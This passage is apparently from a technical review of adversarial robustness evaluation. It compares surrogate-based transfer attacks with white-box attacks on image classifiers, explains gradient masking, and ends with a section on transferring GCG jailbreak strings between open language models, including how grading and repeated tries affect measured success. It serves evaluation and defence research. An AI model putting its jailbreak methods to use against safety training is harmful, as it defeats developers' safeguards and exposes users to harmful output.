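On CIFAR-10, the best attack did 17.19 points of damage from the robust surrogate and 4.61 from undefended ones, so undefended surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of 3.73. The difference can be larger for a single attack, as with AutoAttack, which did eight times as much damage to the CIFAR-10 targets from the robust surrogate as from undefended ones.

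The surrogate also affects which attack looks strongest. OPS does the most damage with undefended surrogates on both datasets, but four attacks beat it on CIFAR-10 when the surrogate is robust. An evaluator who chose OPS after testing with undefended surrogates, then switched to a robust one, would not be using the strongest attack on CIFAR-10.

How robust the surrogate is seems to matter much less than whether it is defended at all. On CIFAR-10, the defended targets lost an average of 7.15 points across the nine attacks when the attacks used the least robust surrogate, 9.00 with the median one and 8.27 with the most robust. Fenaux and colleagues also tested one surrogate from each tenth of the robustness ranking. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant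 factor, but ten surrogates are too few to show this, since even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. Still, the results give an attacker no reason to prefer the most robust model available.

Even with robust surrogates, transfer attacks make defended models look much more robust than white-box attacks do. The 17 defended ImageNet targets correctly classify an average of 71.7% of unattacked images, and 63.5% under the most damaging transfer attack, Admix from the most robust surrogate. The nine defended models in *RobustBlack*, which come from the same ranking, average 48.3% under white-box attack. Their accuracies range from 25.3% to 59.6%, so even the best of them is below the 63.5% average under transfer attack.

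If the 17 targets are about as robust as the nine, a white-box attack would lower their accuracy by roughly 23 points. The 8.15-point drop from Admix would be about a third of that, and the 4.88-point drop from AutoAttack, using the same surrogate, would be about a fifth. AutoAttack may be poorly suited to transfer because it stops attacking an image once one of its four attacks has fooled the surrogate.

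### Undefended targets and the size of the budget

Robust surrogates are a poor choice against undefended targets at the standard budgets. In Djilani and colleagues' test, switching to them lowered success rates on the undefended ResNet50 by an average of 35.19 points. GHOST fell from 49.36% to 17.95% and BASES from 81.08% to 17.94%. LGV lost only 6 points, perhaps because its extra training makes a robust surrogate more like an ordinary one. Fenaux and colleagues found the same exception on CIFAR-10, where LGV lowered undefended targets' accuracy by 89.5 points with the most robust surrogate and no other attack lowered it by more than 27.

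Awad and colleagues found the opposite at 16/255. Their undefended targets were 26.6% accurate under attacks from robust surrogates and 32.9% accurate under attacks from standard ones. The larger budget probably explains the disagreement. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD at 16/255 fooled undefended targets 6.2% of the time when the surrogate was an undefended ResNet-50 and 78.5% when it was a robust Swin-B. At 4/255, PGD from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an undefended ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

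Awad and colleagues mapped which pixels influence a model, and their maps suggest a reason. For a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the bird's head, body and legs, while a standard one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Attacks on a robust surrogate therefore have to disturb the object itself, which may be enough to confuse almost any model when the budget is large. When the budget is small, an undefended target's sensitivity to texture is easier to exploit, and a standard surrogate is more likely to share that sensitivity.

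*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* objects to testing at the usual perturbation limit of 16/255, because attacks at that size may succeed by damaging the image in ways that would lower any model's accuracy.

### How much extra distortion a robust surrogate saves

Awad and colleagues' results can also be used to estimate how much more distortion a transfer attack needs than a white-box one. Their transfer attack, MIG, adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one. They ran it with changes of up to 16/255 from four small surrogates against eight larger targets, using standard versions of each and versions adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 2/255.

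The attack reduced the adversarially trained targets' average accuracy to 13.2% when it used robust surrogates. White-box PGD reduced the same models' accuracy to 16.0% at 4/255 and 10.1% at 5/255. By interpolation, the transfer attack matched a white-box attack at about 4.5/255, so it needed about 3.6 times the budget. With standard surrogates, it reduced accuracy only to 48.1%, which a white-box attack achieved at about 1.2/255, so it needed more than 13 times the budget.

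Under the linear formula, these factors correspond to a gradient alignment of about 0.28 with robust surrogates and 0.07 with standard ones. These estimates are rough because the two attacks used different algorithms and different numbers of images, and the formula is unreliable at 16/255. A white-box attack stronger than 20-step PGD would make both factors larger.

Architecture still matters when both the surrogate and the target are robust. Attacks built on the small robust vision transformer reduced a larger robust one to 6.9% accuracy, while attacks built on the three robust convolutional surrogates reduced it to between 17% and 22%. The transformer was the weakest of the four robust surrogates against convolutional targets.

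### Weaknesses shared within a defence family

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that defences with the same aim tend to keep the same weaknesses, so a public model can expose private models of the same type. One experiment used each of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers as a surrogate for the other three. The attack was plain PGD with ten steps at 4/255, on 500 images that all the models classified correctly.

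| Target | Success of white-box PGD | Success from the other three robust models | Best transfer result as a share of white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 1.4–2.2% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 6.8–7.4% | 23% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 3.6–5.4% | 17% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 7.4–13.6% | 32% |

The same attack from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. A robust surrogate is a large improvement, but it still misses at least two failures for every three that the white-box attack finds. The true shortfall is probably larger, because ten-step PGD is a weak white-box attack. In *RobustBlack*, AutoAttack succeeded 43.84% and 28.01% of the time on what appear to be the same ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B. The images in the later study may also have been easier to classify, since all the models had to classify them correctly.

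The surrogate-based attacks match the white-box attack more closely on the models' ranking than on their level of robustness. Each surrogate gives the same order for the other three models as the white-box attack, except that two surrogates swap ResNet-50 and Swin-B, whose white-box results are almost identical. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only four models and some of the differences amount to a few images.

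Plain PGD transferred between these robust models about as well as OPS, an attack designed for transfer, with average success rates of 5.8% and 5.9%. From an undefended ResNet-50 to other undefended models, PGD averaged 2.8% and OPS 14.3%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* concludes that transfer between robust models comes more from their shared weaknesses than from sophisticated attack algorithms. The 181-model study only partly supports this, because VNI-FGSM did much more damage than OPS when both used the same robust CIFAR-10 surrogate.

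Surrogate attacks came closest to matching white-box attacks when the surrogate and target shared most of their parts. The researchers attacked versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, that differed only in their image encoder. Three of the versions had adversarially trained encoders. White-box attacks on these succeeded 12.8% to 13.8% of the time, and attacks transferred from one to another succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. The best pair reached about 90% of the white-box success rate. Attacks from the version with the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. All these attacks used the target's exact language model, which an outsider would rarely have.

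The study tested attacks on purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The attacker had the classifier's weights but not the purifier, and substituted DDIM, a diffusion model that removes noise in a few steps. The attack succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across eight other purifiers, compared with 16.5% for PGD attacks that ignored the purifier. Against DiffPure, another diffusion-based purifier, replacing DDIM with a simple averaging filter reduced the success rate from 63.6% to 7.4%.

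These results show that robust accuracy is low, at most 36.4% for DiffPure on the images tested. They don't show how close this estimate is to a white-box estimate, because the study reports no white-box results for the diffusion targets. Computing gradients through many of these purifiers takes too much memory.

### Choosing a surrogate for each target

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, asked how well an attacker could do by picking the best surrogate for each target. They argue that success rates can make a bad surrogate look good, because an attack on a very robust surrogate needs a large change to the input, which will fool a weaker target even if the direction of the change is poorly suited to it. They therefore compared the smallest distortion each attack needed.

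For each image $j$, let $d_j$ be the length of the smallest successful change, averaged over the pixel values. The score places a transfer attack between a query-based attack and a white-box one:

$$T=\frac{\sum_j \big(d_j^{\text{query}}-d_j^{\text{transfer}}\big)}{\sum_j \big(d_j^{\text{query}}-d_j^{\text{white}}\big)}$$

A score of 1 means that the transfer attack needs as little distortion as the white-box attack. A score of 0 means that it needs as much as the query-based attack, and a negative score means that it needs more. The white-box reference was the best of four attacks, and the query-based reference was the best of three attacks that use only the target's labels, with 2,000 queries each.

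Maho and colleagues used 100 images and 48 ImageNet models, one of them adversarially trained for high robustness. They did not use surrogates from the target's architecture family. The table gives average scores for DI, the best of their three transfer attacks.

| How the attacker chooses | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By similarity to the target's predictions | 0.18 | 0.59 |
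| By success against the attacker's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| By both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.72 |

With a randomly chosen surrogate, the transfer attack needed more distortion on average than a query-based attack with no surrogate. Choosing the surrogate well made a large difference, and so did using three surrogates. But adding more didn't always help. Against one target, 20 random surrogates scored 0.47, while three well-chosen ones scored 0.56.

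The best surrogate also depends on the image. On about 40% of the images, another surrogate would work better than the best single surrogate for the target.

An attack can score above 0.5 and still need much more distortion than a white-box attack. Against one target, a small CoatLite model, the white-box attack fooled half the images with a distortion of 0.19 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), while the query-based attack needed 9.7. If those were the average distortions, a score of 0.52 would mean a distortion of about 4.8, or 25 times the white-box figure, and a score of 0.72 would mean about 15 times.

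The comparison also favours the transfer attack because Maho and colleagues assume the attacker knows exactly how far to move each image in the chosen direction before the target's prediction changes. They note that a real attacker would need a few queries per image to find this distance.

### Ensembles and queries to the target

Hybrid attacks such as BASES are designed to find the right surrogates automatically by reweighting them in response to the target's outputs. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by comparing these attacks with simpler ones that are never refined using the target's outputs. They used 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which varied the surrogates' architectures and included robust targets. They found that adjusting the attack through queries brought "little to no benefit", contrary to the claims of earlier papers, and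 that existing methods did badly in the harder settings.

This fits the results for BASES, which improved greatly with robust surrogates on Swin-L but not at all with extra computation on the defended ResNet50. Square's results on the same models show that queries are still useful for searching without surrogates.

### What a closed target hides

These experiments show how to get a better estimate, but to follow most of the advice, an attacker needs to know whether the target is defended, what kind of defence it uses and preferably its architecture. The owner of a closed system may not disclose any of this.

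Wrongly guessing whether the target is defended can make an attack much weaker. In the 181-model study, VNI-FGSM from undefended surrogates produced an average error rate of 85.6% on undefended CIFAR-10 targets, compared with 29.8% from the median robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues also modelled the choice as a game in which the owner decides whether to defend the model and the attacker tries to choose a matching surrogate. Knowing the owner's decision gained the attacker at most 1.04 points, because the owner in this game nearly always defends the model and the attacker's best guess is therefore usually right. An evaluator testing one particular closed model can't assume that its owner has defended it.

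Comparing the target's outputs with those of candidate surrogates can help in choosing a surrogate, but it requires queries. Maho and colleagues used 200 queries per target, with ordinary images, but the queries added little. Choosing surrogates by how well their attacks fooled the attacker's other models scored 0.38 without querying the target, compared with 0.40 for both methods together. However, nearly all the models in the study were undefended. If a closed target is defended and the attacker's models are not, the query-free method would probably select the wrong surrogates.

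The problem is often hard to see in published results, because researchers try several surrogates and attacks on the target and then highlight the best. The 17.19-point loss on CIFAR-10 is the highest from 27 combinations of attack and robust surrogate. An outsider choosing at random among the nine attacks on the same surrogate would cause an average loss of 9.00 points. A careful outsider would do better by practicing on public models first, but might not find the best combination.

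To estimate worst-case robustness, an evaluator can try every available surrogate and combine the successes by attack bundling. But to predict what an outsider with a single attempt could do, the evaluator should use other accessible models to choose the surrogate and the attack before testing the target. Five attempts per image simulate an outsider who can submit five versions of each image, which a system that limits or monitors submissions might not allow.

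## Cases where the surrogate attack finds more than the white-box attack

In most of the experiments so far, the white-box attack broke more inputs than the surrogate attack. Occasionally the surrogate attack, which is built on a different model, breaks more. An attacker with the target model's weights could also have run the surrogate attack, so this result means that the white-box attack was poorly chosen or got stuck, and that the robustness figure based on it is too high.

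Suppose the target's loss rises in steps as a pixel gets brighter and is flat between the steps. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so a white-box attack that follows it never changes the pixel. A surrogate trained on the same task without the steps has a loss that rises steadily. Following the surrogate's slope brightens the pixel and raises the target's loss, which exposes a vulnerability that the white-box attack missed.

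### Three ways to lose the gradient

This is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design, and describes three forms.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong, either because a defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because numerical errors corrupt the calculation.

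Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices each time it runs, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the next. One ImageNet defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. Its developers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that an attack over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The developers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns, much as a transfer attack can overfit to its surrogate.

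Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the input through a long chain of computations, because the gradient is a product of the slopes along the chain. Fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to about $10^{-15}$, and fifty slopes of 2 to about $10^{15}$. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker. PixelDefend has such a chain because it uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification. Its developers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and considered attacks through the whole chain impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9% by running the real defence forwards and using an approximation to compute the gradient.

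"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were claimed, but not proven, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

### Thermometer encoding

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how a transfer attack can expose a bad white-box estimate. The defence replaces each colour value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of $l$ ones and zeros:

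$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Brightening the pixel to 0.69 leaves this code unchanged, but at 0.71 another zero becomes a one. The encoding is a staircase like the one above, and its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist.

Ordinary gradient descent can't work on this encoding, so the developers designed their own white-box attack, LS-PGA, to search over the encoded values. They also used it for adversarial training. The resulting CIFAR-10 model kept 80% accuracy under LS-PGA at a budget of 0.031, but when the developers transferred attacks from an ordinary adversarially trained model, accuracy fell to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took the transferred attacks' greater success as a sign of shattered gradients.

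They repaired the white-box attack with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the method they also used on PixelDefend. For the gradient, it replaces the encoding with a smooth version:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big)$$

For 0.66, the first six entries are now 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and each changes whenever the pixel does. This attack reduced the model's accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against LS-PGA, which was too weak to prepare the model for a better attack.

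The transfer attack showed that 80% was too high, but its figure of 67% was still 37 points above the repaired attack's result. An evaluator who discovers gradient masking this way shouldn't report the surrogate's figure instead.

A closer surrogate wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth approximation for both the output and the gradient, in effect attacking a smoothed copy of the target and transferring the result. This was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend. BPDA does better because it uses the real model's output at every step, so it can correct for errors in the approximate gradient.

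### Poisoning attacks that stop too soon

A white-box attack can also fail when the gradient is accurate, by stopping at a small peak in the target's loss and missing a much higher one further away. If a surrogate's loss is smoother and lacks the small peak, an attack on the surrogate may reach the higher one.

Demontis and colleagues think this happened in their experiments on poisoning, which corrupts the training data. Poisoning is harder to optimise than an attack on a trained model, because each change to a poisoned example changes the model that training produces. They added up to 125 poisoned images to 500 training images of handwritten 8s and 9s, then measured the error on 1,000 clean test images. In some cases, poison designed for a surrogate caused more errors in the target than poison designed for the target.

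The poisoned images fit this explanation. Those designed for strongly regularised models had changed visibly, while those designed for weakly regularised models differed little from their starting images, as one would expect if the attack had stopped at a nearby peak. The explanation fits less well with the findings that the best surrogates generally had about as much regularisation as the target and that, among support vector machines, surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets did better. Surrogate smoothness may explain some of the reversals, but it isn't a reliable basis for choosing a surrogate for poisoning.

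A white-box attacker can reduce the risk of getting stuck in a local optimum by starting from several points. Demontis and colleagues did this when attacking trained models with curved boundaries. They started once from the original image and once from an image of the opposite class, which they first moved to the nearest point within the budget. The attacker could also start from the surrogate's solution and continue with the target's gradient. Attacks on text, which have to search over discrete words, often get stuck as well.

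### Models trained with differential privacy

Training that isn't meant as a defence can also cause gradient masking. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much a model can reveal about any single training example. The usual method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise, whose size depends on a setting $\sigma$. Earlier researchers had found that some values of $C$ and $\sigma$ seemed to make models more robust to gradient-based attacks.

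Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested this on MNIST with two small networks. On one network, with $C=10$ and $\sigma$ of 2 or 3, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even at a large budget of 0.3 per pixel. PGD showed no such plateau on the other network.

They then ran two attacks that measure distortion by the $\ell_2$ norm. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a white-box search for the smallest change that causes an error. Boundary Attack is query-based and uses only the model's labels. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original along the edge of the misclassified region. The table gives results for the first network, including three further models that Boenisch and colleagues trained to produce gradient masking.

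| Training | $\ell_2$ distortion for 100% success, Carlini–Wagner | Success of Boundary Attack at $\ell_2$ budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| Private, $\sigma=2$, $C=10$ | 0.29 | 98.3% |
| Private, $\sigma=3$, $C=10$ | 0.50 | 93.6% |
| Masked, $\sigma=2$, $C=5$ | 1.34 | 95.3% |
| Masked, $\sigma=2$, $C=6$ | 1.64 | 80.7% |
| Masked, $\sigma=2$, $C=7$ | 1.82 | 82.7% |

For the two private models on which PGD stalled, a different white-box attack was enough to show that they were fragile. Even the Carlini–Wagner attack made the last three models look more robust than the ordinary model, because it needed more distortion for them, but Boundary Attack broke them far more often. Most of their gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

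Boundary Attack's success rates aren't directly comparable with PGD's, because the two attacks have different limits on perturbation size. PGD can change all 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of 8.4, well over Boundary Attack's limit of 1. But Boundary Attack could change a single pixel by 1, which exceeds PGD's limit of 0.3 per pixel.

The transfer test avoids this problem. Boenisch and colleagues built PGD attacks on some of the models and tried them on the others, again with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. The models on which direct PGD had stalled were the most vulnerable to these transferred attacks. An evaluator using only direct PGD could therefore have mistaken the most vulnerable models for the most robust.

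### The dispute over DiffPure

DiffPure adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which should remove the attack too. It is hard to attack directly because its output is random and its gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* that DiffPure's high reported white-box robustness was "a false sense of security" because transfer attacks could break the defense.

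They ran 23 transfer attacks against nine defences, using 5,000 ImageNet images that four undefended models had all classified correctly. Most of the attacks had little effect on DiffPure, but two, RFA and CDA, worked well against it. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate. CDA trains a generator to produce the changes to the images, and these changes look much the same from one image to the next.

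| Defence | Errors before attack | Errors under PGD | Errors under RFA | Errors under CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 62.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 62.0% | 26.0% |

All the attacks in the table are transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255. White-box results on ImageNet usually use 4/255, and a successful attack at 16/255 can't contradict a robustness figure measured at 4/255. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about simpler defences that process the input before classification. These defences failed in their tests but are known to resist white-box attacks, and they attribute the difference to white-box attacks changing the input much less. They don't apply the same reasoning to DiffPure.

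The RFA result is weak evidence of a fault specific to DiffPure. If the images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, RFA fooled DiffPure on about 67% of the remaining images and the adversarially trained model on about 51%. Adversarial training generally doesn't rely on gradient masking, so RFA's high success rate against both models at 16/255 is little evidence that DiffPure does.

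CDA gives better evidence of a weakness particular to DiffPure. By the same calculation, it broke about 59% of the remaining images on DiffPure but only 5% on the adversarially trained model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure's random noise can't remove the smooth patterns CDA produces. CDA succeeded on only 3.9% of images against NRP, another purifier, which had learned to remove such patterns. DiffPure does seem to be weak against smooth patterns, but that doesn't show that its white-box figure was wrong at the budget for which it was reported.

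*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* provides better evidence. Its attack went through a substitute purifier with a budget of 4/255, and the resulting images could still fool the classifier after DiffPure had cleaned them. The attacker had the classifier's weights, so this was not a pure transfer attack. The result also shows that using a substitute for part of a defence to compute both the output and the gradient can work if the substitute is close enough, although the same approach had failed on PixelDefend.

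Researchers have also developed attacks specifically for diffusion-based purifiers, including *DiffAttack* (2023). To decide whether a surrogate attack finds more than a direct one on DiffPure, an evaluator would need to run one of these attacks alongside RFA and CDA, with the same images and budget. The direct attack would also need to average over DiffPure's random noise. Otherwise, the surrogate attack might find more only because the direct attack used too few noise samples.

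### What the sanity check can show

Because of these cases, new defences are commonly checked to see whether a white-box attack breaks more inputs than a black-box one, as it should. Athalye and colleagues list failing this check as one sign of obfuscated gradients. Other signs are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't, that a larger perturbation budget doesn't help, or that an attack with no limit on perturbation still fails on some images. They warn that these signs may not catch every case.

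If a black-box attack clearly does better at the same budget, something is wrong with the white-box attack. But small differences in overall accuracy can be noise. On one adversarially trained model in Gomes's tests, accuracy was 36% under SPSA, the query-based attack, and 38% under PGD. Gomes saw no other sign of masking in this model, and the SPSA figure appears to come from only 100 images. Counting the images that only the black-box attack breaks is more reliable, because the white-box attack definitely missed each of them.

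Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because the black-box attack may simply be poor. The linear theory gives a rough idea of how much masking can go unnoticed. Suppose masking leaves a white-box attack with a fraction $q$ of the gain it should have, and a transfer attack achieves a fraction $R$, the gradient alignment. The transfer attack does better only if

$$R > q$$

The previous section estimated an alignment of about 0.07 for standard surrogates against adversarially trained targets, and 0.28 for robust ones. With those values, masking could reduce the white-box attack's gain by 90%, and using a standard surrogate would not reveal it. Using a robust surrogate would reveal a 90% reduction, but not a 70% reduction.

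One of Gomes's models, trained with clipped gradients, easily passed the check because its accuracy was much lower under PGD, a white-box attack (11.5%), than under SPSA, a black-box attack (41.0%). But AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. The model also passed a second check, because PGD reduced accuracy to 0% when the budget was unlimited. It failed a third because a single-step attack left 54% accuracy, far more than AutoAttack did.

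The check can be just as uninformative when the white-box attack greatly overestimates robustness. On Adversarial Interpolation, accuracy was 73.5% under PGD, 73.0% under SPSA and 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD's estimate was at least 34.5 points too high, but SPSA's was only half a point lower than PGD's.

*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports reassuring black-box results for a defence of systems that look for accidents, fights and other unusual events in surveillance video. The table shows results on three video collections, measured by AUROC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen abnormal frame a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%.

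| Attack | Type | TAD | UCF-Crime | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.1% | 80.2% | 78.9% |
| NES | query-based | 84.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Bandit | query-based | 83.5% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | white-box | 77.2% | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| AutoAttack, adapted to video | mostly white-box | 73.1% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| A³ | white-box | 73.6% | 71.5% | 73.6% |

Both query-based attacks did less damage than PGD on all three collections, so FrameShield passed the check. Nafez and colleagues take this as confirmation that its robustness carries over to more realistic attackers. But PGD was far from the worst case. On UCF-Crime, it lowered the score by 1.5 points, while A³, which learns better starting directions from its earlier successes, lowered it by 8.7. The black-box results did not reveal this difference. The stronger white-box attacks that Nafez and colleagues also ran are much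 better evidence for the defence.

The FrameShield paper doesn't report a surrogate attack, although it includes four adversarially trained rival detectors that could have served as surrogates. If attacks from those detectors had transferred poorly, the result would still have needed careful interpretation, because all four were far less robust than FrameShield and may have been badly aligned with it.

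The check can also miss a fault that both attacks share. In another experiment, Nafez and colleagues attacked an undefended detector through its score for the whole video, which is the highest score of any part, so the gradient affected only that part. AUROC on abnormal videos stayed between 45% and 51%. When they attacked the score of every frame instead, AUROC fell below 1%. A surrogate attack on the whole-video score would have had the same flaw, and its failure would have seemed to confirm the white-box result.

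A pass is more informative if the evaluator first tries the surrogate attack on similar models whose white-box results are trustworthy. If it usually finds most of the failures on those models, then finding no more than the white-box attack on a new defence is some evidence against severe masking. But if it usually finds only a twentieth of them, as the transfer attacks from undefended surrogates did on the defended ImageNet models, it would probably find fewer failures than the white-box attack even when masking is severe.

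## Language models: attacks on open models as a test of transfer

A white-box attack usually finds most of the failures of an ordinary image classifier, so its result is a good reference for judging a surrogate attack. White-box attacks on language models are often weak, so if a white-box attack and a surrogate attack both fail, the model may be robust, or both attacks may have missed failures that exist.

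Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers study jailbreaks on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because this lets researchers attack the same model both directly and by transfer.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. To change a token, an attacker has to swap it for another one on the list, which is a much larger change than making a pixel slightly brighter. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it is only a rough guide to which swap will help.

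The standard gradient attack on text is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which has to try many token swaps to find a short string to add to a request. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) estimate that finding a 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. Even so, they call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable".

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can write anything that gets it, so the "for all" in the definition of robust accuracy no longer refers to a fixed set of changes. Researchers limit the search instead, for example to 20 tokens, but a real attacker doesn't have to respect that limit. The natural unit to measure is the request, which counts as broken if any wording around it gets the forbidden answer.

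It is also harder to decide whether an attack worked, because someone or something has to judge whether an answer is harmful, while an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that one such test judged only 28.2% of harmless texts correctly, so it would count most of them as successful attacks. Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, judged 99.0% of the harmless texts correctly, but only 50.8% of answers that began with a refusal and then complied. The *HarmBench* grader agreed with human labels on 93.2% of 600 answers.

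Even a good grader can distort the comparison when transfer is rare. If a grader is wrong with probability $e$ in either direction, an attack with a true success rate of $p$ gets a measured rate of

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e)$$

With $e=6.8\%$, a direct attack that truly succeeds half the time still scores 50%, but a transfer attack that never succeeds scores 6.8%. The distortion is probably smaller in practice, because plain refusals are easier to grade than the mixed answers in the validation set. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing how many tokens the model generates could shift the success rate by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching tests.

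Allowing multiple attempts can also hide the gap between direct and transfer attacks. Suppose a direct attack succeeds on 40% of tries and a transfer attack on 10%, and the tries are independent. With 30 tries per request, the direct attack breaks practically every request and the transfer attack breaks 96%. The two figures are almost the same, even though the surrogate is no better. Extra tries help much less if the attacks fail on the same requests every time.

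### Transfer between open language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG and reported that strings built on open models also worked on other models, including closed commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well such strings transfer among 13 open models.

For each model or group of models, they ran three searches of up to 24 hours, each for a single string that would work on 25 harmful requests. They then tried the strings on the models used to build them and on the others. Llama Guard graded one answer of up to 64 tokens per request. The score is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of harmful answers when the string is added.

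Strings built on the source models from the 2023 work transferred to some targets, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. The developers of these three had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or another model rate higher. Strings built on one such model didn't transfer reliably to another either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat.

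The direct attack on these models was hardly better. On Llama2-13B-Chat, it raised the success rate by an average of 4.0 points. Two of the three strings got no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three of the 25 requests. The direct and transfer attacks give similar measures of this model's robustness, but only because both nearly always fail. The test is also coarse, since an attack that fails on all 25 requests could still have a true success rate as high as about 11%.

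Models given only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, were more vulnerable to both kinds of attack than models trained with preference optimisation. Transfer attacks therefore ranked these two broad groups in the same order as white-box attacks did, as with the two groups of defended image classifiers in *RobustBlack*. There were exceptions, such as OpenChat-3.5-7B, which resisted transfer without preference optimisation. The comparison also makes transfer look more effective than it usually is, because Meade and colleagues show the best of 21 sources for each target.

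Meade and colleagues count a rise of about 20 points as large for a transferred string, because most strings produce a rise of about 50 points or less even on the model used to build them. A good transfer result is therefore roughly 40% of a good direct one.

Attacks separated the two groups much better than ordinary safety tests did. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to imitate Llama2-7B-Chat. Without an attack, the imitation gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with 0.0% for Llama2-7B-Chat. GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps of its search, while the original was much slower and harder to break.

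These results don't contradict the 2023 measurements. Meade and colleagues reproduced some of those measurements, used a stricter grader, and added targets with more safety training. They don't claim that transferable strings are impossible to find. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, has a more cautious title and describes the strings as "not consistently transferable".

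### Separating the surrogate from the shared string

A transferred string usually has to work on many requests as well as on a new model. If an evaluator compares it with a direct attack that builds a new string for each request, both requirements contribute to the gap in success rates, so the gap overstates the effect of using a surrogate.

Mazeika and colleagues ran three versions of GCG, which help separate the effect of using surrogates from the effect of using one string for many requests. The first version builds a string on the target for each request. The second builds a single string on the target for many requests. The third, the transfer version, also builds a single string for many requests, but on four models at once: the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and of Vicuna. Comparing the second and third versions gives a better estimate of what the attacker loses by using surrogates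 than comparing the first and third. An evaluator should leave the four source models out of this comparison because the transfer attack uses their gradients.

The full benchmark has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text-only, and covers 33 models. Each model gives one deterministic answer of up to 512 tokens to each test input. Zephyr 7B trained with R2D2, a form of adversarial training that uses GCG, was the most robust model against all three versions of GCG. Averaged over the three versions, attacks succeeded on it about a quarter as often as on Llama 2 13B, the next most robust.

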